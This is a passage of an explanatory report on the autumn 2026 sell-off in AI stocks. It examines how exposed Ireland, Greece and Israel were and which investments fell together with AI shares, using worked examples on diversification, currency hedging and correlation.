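The S&P 500 passed the milder threshold in November, when it closed about 12% below its October record. By 27 November it had recovered to about 7% below the record. If the effects are proportional, as the ministry's two scenarios imply, a lasting 7% fall would reduce Irish domestic demand by around 1.1%. The true effect could be larger, because AI shares fell much further than the market, and Ireland depends more on technology companies than on American business in general. It could also be smaller if companies kept building and hiring despite lower share prices. No estimate based on the rout itself was found.

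The Central Bank published its second review of the year on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026) describes Ireland as particularly exposed because it relies on Big Tech for tax and jobs. The bank was also concerned that global growth depends on AI investment, much of it funded by debt, as The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising* explains. But the bank found Irish households and businesses in good financial health, and it left its mortgage rules and capital requirements for banks unchanged.

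Conor O'Toole, an economist at the Economic and Social Research Institute, a Dublin think tank, had gone further in December 2025. He said he felt the AI risk was larger for Ireland than for any other economy outside the United States, The Irish Times (2025) reported. That seems too strong, given how far Korean shares fall in MSCI's stress test. The finance ministry's claim that Ireland is among the most exposed advanced economies is easier to defend.

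### Greece

Four banks (National Bank of Greece, Eurobank, Alpha Bank and Piraeus) make up much of the Athens market, alongside utilities and consumer companies. The banks earn most of their money by lending to Greek households and businesses. A hotel on Crete, for example, does not rely on demand for data centres to repay its loan, so a fall in AI profits would have little direct effect on the banks' profits. Greek electricity companies that serve general demand would not count as AI companies under MSCI's rules either.

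This is a good reason to expect that Athens fell less than New York, but this report lacks the Athens index figures for October and November 2026 needed to check this.

Greece is probably most vulnerable through foreign funds, which are large investors in its companies. A fund that has lost money on AI may sell its Greek shares to pay clients who withdraw their money. For example, if foreigners owned 60% of a market worth €100 billion and sold 3% of their holdings, they would sell €1.8 billion of shares, equal to nine days of trading at a normal €200 million a day. Sales of that size would barely affect prices in New York, but they could lower Greek prices even if no Greek company had lost a customer.

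The rout could also affect Greece through borrowing costs, but more slowly. Greece still has one of the largest public debts in Europe relative to its economy, but it owes much of it to other European governments and their rescue funds and will repay them over decades. If its debt equals 140% of GDP and it refinances 5% of that in a year, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates costs 0.07% of GDP in the first full year. Greek banks and companies that sell bonds to investors would pay higher rates sooner. In autumn 2026 higher energy prices were already pushing up European interest rates, so it would be hard to tell how much of any increase came from AI.

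The ECB economists' estimate of euro-area households' technology shares includes Greek savers, but no separate figure for Greece was found. Greek pensions probably add little exposure, because the state pays most of them from current workers' contributions and taxes rather than from investments. A slump in AI stocks would affect those pensions only if it reduced Greek wages and employment.

### Israel

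When investors sell AI stocks, they also sell shares in some Israeli companies. Among them are Nova and Camtek, which make equipment that chipmakers use to measure and inspect their products, and Tower Semiconductor, which makes chips. All three trade in both Tel Aviv and New York. If their prices fall overnight in New York, they have to fall in Tel Aviv too, because otherwise traders could buy the shares in New York and sell them for more in Tel Aviv. Banks, insurers and property companies dilute the effect on the Tel Aviv market as a whole. According to MSCI, Israel's strength is in digital services.

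Israeli savers also became more exposed in the years before the rout, when many moved their pension and provident funds into options that track the S&P 500. Provident funds are long-term savings accounts that fund managers invest for workers and other savers. On Meketa's estimate for the US market, nearly half the money in such an option was in AI companies. No figure was found for the total amount in these options in autumn 2026, which would show how much the whole country had at stake.

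The shekel can soften the loss, since it has tended to weaken when American shares fall and strengthen when they rise. This is partly because of how Israeli institutions manage their currency risk. Suppose a pension fund has 100 million shekels, including 40 million in US shares. It wants only 20% of its money to depend on the dollar, so it agrees to sell 20 million shekels' worth of dollars at a future date.

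If US shares then fall by 10%, the fund's American holding is worth 36 million shekels and the whole fund is worth 96 million. Its dollar exposure falls to 16 million shekels (36 − 20), but its 20% target is now 19.2 million, so it has to buy 3.2 million shekels' worth of dollars. When many institutions do this together, the dollar rises against the shekel. When US shares rise, they sell dollars and the shekel strengthens.

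The table applies this to a saver whose S&P 500 option has no currency hedge. The 4% currency moves are invented.

| US shares | Dollar against the shekel | Saver's return in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 10% | Rises 4% | −6.4% |
| Fall 10% | Unchanged | −10% |
| Rise 10% | Falls 4% | +5.6% |

An Israeli with dollar shares therefore tends to lose less in a fall and gain less in a boom than an American. The pattern doesn't always hold, because war, interest rates and foreign investment in Israeli companies also move the shekel. Savers in a currency-hedged option don't get this protection.

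A weaker shekel would also help exporters that earn dollars and pay Israeli wages. They would need the help because technology accounted for roughly half of Israel's exports in the years before 2026. Companies at the centre of the rout also own some of the industry. Nvidia, for example, has employed many engineers in Israel since it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. As in Ireland, the state taxes high salaries and pay in shares, so its revenue would fall if technology companies cut jobs or their share prices stayed low.

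One worker can be exposed in all these ways at once. An engineer at a chip company in Haifa may receive part of her pay in company shares, keep her pension in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and lose her job in the same slump that cuts the value of both.

Walla reported on the fall in AI shares in mid-October, so the sell-off was news in Israel early on. We found no data on how the Tel Aviv indexes and the shekel moved during the rout, no current figure for technology's share of taxes, and no warning from the Bank of Israel.

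### The main channels side by side

"Not found" in the table marks a missing figure, not a small exposure. There are too many of them to rank the countries.

| Channel | Ireland | Greece | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local share index | Banks, an airline, food and building materials | Mostly banks and utilities | Banks and property, with some chip and software companies |
| Index during the rout | +0.32% on 16 November, −0.13% on 18 November; full period not found | Not found | Not found |
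| Households' own investments | €35.1 billion, including €1.6 billion directly in the Magnificent Seven | Not found | Not found |
| Pensions and similar savings | €312 billion including insurance; AI share not found | Mostly state pensions without invested assets | Many savers in S&P 500 options; total not found |
| Technology's share of jobs | Just over 6% | Not found | Not found |
| Technology's share of taxes | 17% of income tax, over 20% of corporation tax | Not found | Not found |
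| Trade | Data centres are 13% of imports | Not found | Technology was roughly half of exports before 2026; current share not found |
| Main financial link | US companies' investment and profits | Foreign shareholders, borrowing costs | US share prices and the shekel |
| Official estimate of a slump | Domestic demand 1.6% lower if US shares fall 10%, about 3.25% lower if they fall 20% | Not found | Not found |

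## Which investments fell with AI stocks and which did not

Diversification means spreading money across investments so that they don't all lose value at once. Before the autumn of 2026, many investors thought they had diversified by owning shares in several industries and countries, along with some bonds. The rout tested whether each of those holdings moved independently of AI stocks.

CFi.CN reported that from 30 September to 6 November, AI-related sectors fell by about 14%, while a basket of industries with little AI exposure rose by about 5%. These figures almost certainly come from MSCI's November post, *The AI sell-off puts diversification to the test*, because they cover the same dates and the same index as MSCI's $6 trillion loss total. The research also found that choosing different industries was a clearer way to spread AI risk than choosing different countries.

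On those figures, a portfolio with half its money in each group would have lost 4.5%. One with 26% in AI and 74% in low-AI industries would have broken even. A global index fund had more in AI companies, about 37% on Meketa's estimate, and the rest included industrial and energy companies, which also fell.

### Returns up to 6 November

In *Diversification & Drawdowns*, Carlson (2026) measured how far each part of the US market had fallen from its recent high by the close on 5 November. The table combines his figures with MSCI's, Reuters' figure for two neoclouds, and a figure for chip shares from a headline on the page of Yicai's *全球AI投资逻辑生变* (2026). The US figures are in dollars, and MSCI's probably are too.

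| Investment | Change | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and Nebius | −50% or worse | 6 October to 5 November |
| Chip shares | −30% | Five weeks to early November |
| US technology sector | Almost −20% | Recent high to 5 November |
| AI-related sectors | About −14% | 30 September to 6 November |
| US industrials, communication services and energy | −10% or worse | Recent highs to 5 November |
| S&P 500 | Just over −6% | Recent high to 5 November |
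| US materials, property, financials, health care and consumer staples | Less than 3% down | Recent highs to 5 November |
| Low-AI industries | About +5% | 30 September to 6 November |

The table omits Taiwan, Japan, smaller companies, an equal-weighted S&P 500, government bonds, corporate bonds and gold because comparable returns for these weeks are missing. Only daily figures are available for Korea. AI software rose during the summer decline, but it is unclear whether it did so again in the autumn because there is no separate figure for that period.

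The last two rows are more consistent than they seem. An industry that gained 8% in October and then fell 3% would be about 5% above its September level and 3% below its high.

The fall in technology stocks alone could explain almost all of the S&P 500's decline. If the sector made up a third of the index, a 19% drop would have lowered the index by 6.3%, which is about what it lost. The other industries together must then have been roughly flat.

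Most of the S&P 500's fall came in one day. On the evening of 4 November the index was only about 2% below its record, while the Nasdaq Composite was already down about 5%. The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Other industries had offset much of the fall in technology in October, but they offset far less of it on 5 November, when the Nasdaq's 5.5% loss was only about 1.25 times the S&P 500's. The Magnificent Seven accounted for only 36% of the value that S&P 500 companies lost that day, according to Yicai's figures. The rest included losses at chipmakers such as Broadcom and Micron.

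An equal-weighted index, which gives every company the same weight, depends much less on the largest companies. *The illusion of diversification in an AI-obsessed market* (Atefi, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that ten technology companies with a large stake in data centres make up roughly 40% of the S&P 500. In an equal-weighted version they would make up 2%. If all ten fell by 20% and nothing else moved, the ordinary index would lose 8% and the equal-weighted one 0.4%. The real difference is smaller because other shares usually fall too. But an equal-weighted version probably did much better than the ordinary index on 4 December, when the S&P 500 fell even though more of its stocks rose than fell.

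### Why foreign shares gave less protection

Carlson put the one-day fall on 5 November at 6% for emerging markets and almost 14% for South Korea. Yicai reported a fall of just over 5% for the Kospi, Korea's main share index. Both can be right, because the Seoul exchange had closed before New York opened, so the Kospi's fall came before the American sell-off. Carlson was probably using a fund of Korean shares that trades in New York. If so, the fund's price fell by about 5% to catch up with Seoul and by another 9% or so as traders guessed what would happen there the next morning.

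Korean stocks made up almost 20% of MSCI's emerging markets index, so a 14% fall in Korea would account for about 2.7 points of the index's 6% fall. An American who had bought an emerging markets fund to avoid US technology stocks would have lost more that day than in an S&P 500 fund.

MSCI's index of Asia-Pacific shares outside Japan lost 2.7% in the week to 23 October, its fourth weekly fall in a row, according to EconoTimes' *MSCI Asia-Pacific Ex-Japan Index Falls 2.7% for Week on AI Concerns* (2026). Japan's Nikkei fell 1.3% that Friday, as doubts about AI spending spread from the United States.

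Principal Financial Group, a US asset manager, expected this kind of spillover because Korean and Taiwanese companies earn so much from the American AI cycle. It also found that shared dependence on AI and energy imports was making regions more alike. Much of Korea's and Taiwan's oil and gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so both markets are vulnerable to a war in the Middle East as well as an AI slump.

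An investor's choice of industry can matter more than their choice of country. In India, the Nifty IT index of IT companies gained 18.06% in October, while the Nifty AI Catalysts index of AI-linked companies lost 3.79%, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% that month. Indian IT companies mostly sell programming and support to foreign businesses, work that investors had feared AI would replace. Doubts about AI may therefore have helped their shares, though the shares may just have been recovering from earlier losses. An investor who bought Indian stocks for protection could have gained or lost, depending on which of the two groups they chose.

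### Why investments that looked separate fell together

Sector names are part of the explanation. S&P puts Alphabet and Meta in communication services, so that sector's fall of more than 10% was largely a fall in AI companies. Similarly, Atefi points out that an investor who adds a value fund to balance a technology fund may find chipmakers among the largest holdings of both.

Industrial companies fell because some of them sell to the same customers as chipmakers. Caterpillar is best known for diggers, but it also supplies power equipment to data centres. Its shares dropped 2.5% before the market opened on 20 November, as Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported. A company's shares can fall for this reason even if most of its sales don't come from AI. Suppose investors pay $25 for each dollar of a machinery maker's yearly profit because they expect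 data centre orders to increase that profit. If they lose that confidence and will pay only $20, the shares fall by 20% even if the company hasn't lost any orders.

On the day of the November crash, MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026) described a Citrini Research report recommending overlooked real-economy shares because inflation and interest rates were high. By that evening, industrials and energy were both more than 10% below their highs. These falls count against advice to switch into the "real economy", although energy shares may have fallen for reasons other than the AI rout, such as the price of oil.

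The cloud companies' shares rose in some sell-offs and fell in others. On 14 September, Nvidia fell by more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, because investors thought they could profit from cutting capital spending, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). On 20 November, Meta and Microsoft each fell by more than 1% in early trading, along with the chipmakers.

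The difference may lie in why investors expected less spending. If a cloud company cuts its capex from $100 billion to $80 billion, its suppliers lose $20 billion in sales and it keeps the cash. The cut helps its shareholders if the company was about to overbuild. But if it cuts because customers won't pay for AI, it also loses income it expected from data centres it has already built. Its shares and its suppliers' shares can then fall together.

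Shares of unrelated companies can also fall together because the same funds own them. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows another $100 million, and puts half of the total into AI shares and half into health care shares. If the AI shares fall by 20%, the fund has $180 million in shares, of which $80 million is its own money. To get back to two dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it must sell $20 million of shares. It may sell health care shares because they have held their price, and if many funds do the same, those shares fall too.

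Hedge funds cut their borrowing after the summer losses, but the evidence of forced selling in November is weaker. Investors took money out of industrial, energy and health care ETFs in the worst week of the rout. Those withdrawals are consistent with forced selling, but also with nervousness among ordinary savers.

### Why health care and banks held up

Companies in the best-performing sectors mostly sell to people who don't buy AI chips, and a vote to limit data centres gives those people no reason to stop buying medicine or repaying their mortgages. Benoit Anne of the fund manager MFS told Yicai that investors were repricing the political and regulatory risks of a fast-growing industry, not reacting to a weaker economy. Combined profits at the S&P 500 companies that had reported for the third quarter were up 28.3%.

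These shares had also risen less beforehand. Carlson thought it made sense that the parts of the market that had gained the most were now losing the most.

Money leaving AI may also have supported them. The Information's *Where Investors Are Going to Escape AI* reported in August that investors looking for alternatives had sent bursts of billions of dollars into insurers and small companies, where the money could have an outsize effect. If investors move $10 billion from a group of companies worth $20 trillion to a group worth $1 trillion, they sell 0.05% of the first group and buy 1% of the second.

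If insurance stocks rise mainly because investors are selling Nvidia, they offer less protection than they seem to, because they may fall when those investors buy Nvidia back. Someone who bought insurance stocks near the end of the AI sell-off could lose money in the recovery.

### Whether real diversifiers remained

Months before the rout, investment firms disagreed about which investments would fall with AI stocks. FTSE Russell took the gloomier view in a June report, which Randall described in *AI rally papers over a fragile market as old hedges stop working* (2026). Fewer than 15 companies had produced more than half of the total return on FTSE Russell's All-World index since the April low, and together with the rest of the technology sector they had produced 75%. Taiwan's weight in the firm's emerging markets index had grown from roughly 19% to about 33% in a year, so emerging markets,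 the usual alternative to American shares, had become more dependent on chips. OMFIF's *The global market tilt towards AI* (2026) also found that concentration was rising in both developed and emerging markets.

FTSE Russell's warning that bonds were tending to move in the same direction as shares was at least as important. The correlation between the two over the previous 52 weeks had risen to +0.44, compared with a ten-year trend of −0.2. A correlation is 1 if two investments always move together, −1 if they always move in opposite directions and 0 if their moves are unrelated.

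The effect on a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds can be worked out from its volatility, the usual size of its ups and downs. Suppose shares have a volatility of 16% a year and bonds 6%. The portfolio's volatility is then:

√((0.6 × 16)² + (0.4 × 6)² + 2 × correlation × (0.6 × 16) × (0.4 × 6))

| The other 40% of the portfolio | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|
| Bonds with a correlation of −0.2 | 9.4% |
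| Cash | 9.6% |
| Bonds with a correlation of +0.44 | 10.9% |
| More shares | 16% |

When the correlation between bonds and shares is −0.2, bonds reduce a portfolio's risk slightly more than cash does, because they tend to gain when shares fall. At +0.44, they leave the portfolio riskier than cash would. Bonds had therefore become a poor hedge, but a portfolio that included them was still much steadier than one with only shares.

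Helen Jewell, who oversees international share funds at BlackRock, argued in her July column for The Jakarta Post, *AI has not killed equity diversification* (2026), that some investments still offered real diversification. But she also found that over the previous 12 months MSCI's main global index had moved closely with AI stocks (a correlation of 0.79) and with momentum (0.76), so a global index fund was less diversified than its buyers might expect.

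However, 0.79 is less alarming than it looks. AI companies are a large part of the index, so it has to move with them to some extent, whatever other shares do. If AI companies have a weight w in the index, are k times as volatile as other shares, and have a correlation of ρ with them, the correlation between the index and AI stocks is:

(w × k + (1 − w) × ρ) ÷ √(w² × k² + (1 − w)² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × k × ρ)

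With a 37% weight in the index and twice the volatility of other shares, AI shares would have a correlation of 0.79 with the index even if their correlation with other shares were only about 0.1. If AI shares were only one and a half times as volatile, the same correlation with the index would imply a correlation of about 0.3 with other shares. In either case, other shares would have moved fairly independently of AI shares that year, and an investor could have diversified by looking beyond the index.

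MSCI's autumn figures support Jewell's argument about industries, since they show a 5% gain while AI stocks fell 14%, which is what a real diversifier should deliver. FTSE Russell's finding about the 15 companies also supports her argument, because a narrow rally leaves most other shares with smaller gains to lose. The drop in Korean shares supports FTSE Russell's concern about emerging markets and is a good reason to check what a foreign fund owns before treating it as protection.

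FTSE Russell's warning about bonds fits the autumn, when interest rates were rising. If yields rise by half a percentage point, a bond fund with a duration of seven years loses about 3.5%. MSCI had predicted from its stress test that bonds would cushion an AI slump better than investing across different countries would. Without bond returns for these weeks, it is hard to say which view was closer to the truth. Inflation-linked bonds were unlikely to protect investors much differently from ordinary bonds, because FTSE Russell put the correlation between the two at +0.88.

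### The cost of avoiding AI

Three days after the crash, CNN's *AI nerves reinforce age-old investing lesson* (2026) told readers to diversify. Investors who had diversified by leaving AI stocks in earlier years would have missed large gains. According to CFi.CN, low-AI industries lagged well behind during the boom that began in late 2022.

Even after October's losses, US technology shares were up 20.20% for the year by 3 November, compared with 11.77% for the whole US market, according to EconoTimes' *Morningstar’s 2016 Index Expansion Did Not Measure AI Concentration* (2026). If technology made up a third of the market at the start of the year, everything else gained about 7.6%, and an investor with $10,000 in the market would have earned about $420 less by leaving technology out.

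The cost of holding fewer AI stocks was much larger over the whole boom. AI stocks gained more than 500% between ChatGPT's release and their October peak, or about 59% a year. If low-AI industries earned 10% a year, an investor who moved 10% of a portfolio from AI to them would have given up about 4.9 percentage points of return in a typical year. From 30 September to 6 November, the same move would have added about 1.9 points, which would make up for less than five months of that lost return.

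This calculation is based on one of the steepest rises in market history, so it probably exaggerates what avoiding AI will cost in future. It also assumes that the investor moved that part of the portfolio completely out of AI. Carlson recommends index funds as a compromise because they hold the winners, whichever those turn out to be, though they also hold the losers at full weight just before a crash.

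Kumar (2026) argues in *7IM's Ben Kumar* that diversified portfolios rest on accepting that nobody knows when the market's main story will change. People had expected trouble for AI stocks through most of 2026, he writes, but no one foresaw the form it took. On this view, investors should judge low-AI holdings as they would insurance, which can be worth buying even if it usually costs money. Five good weeks for low-AI shares are a weak guide to how much to buy.

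### How much a few weeks can prove

MSCI's comparison covers only 27 trading days, so a measured correlation of 0.3 between AI shares and another investment would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. An investment with a correlation of −0.1 would be a mild hedge against AI shares, while one with a correlation of 0.6 would fall in most AI sell-offs.

MSCI's comparison also ended before the worst week, 16 to 20 November, when the S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Nasdaq 10%. Meketa estimated that AI companies made up about 48% of the US market, so they would have had to fall by 18% to cause the whole loss on their own. That seems unlikely because the Nasdaq, where many of the biggest AI companies trade, lost only 10%. If AI companies fell by 12%, other shares must have fallen by about 5.5% on average. Low-AI industries may have done better than that, but their 5% gain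 could have shrunk or disappeared within two weeks of MSCI's closing date.

The rout was also fairly mild for the market as a whole. Carlson calculates that the S&P 500's largest peak-to-trough fall each year has averaged 14% since 1990. At its lowest weekly close in November, the index was about 12% below its record, while the US economy was growing and companies' profits were rising. If AI stocks fell much further and caused a recession, banks would lose money on loans and shops would lose customers, so the shares that held up in October might fall too.
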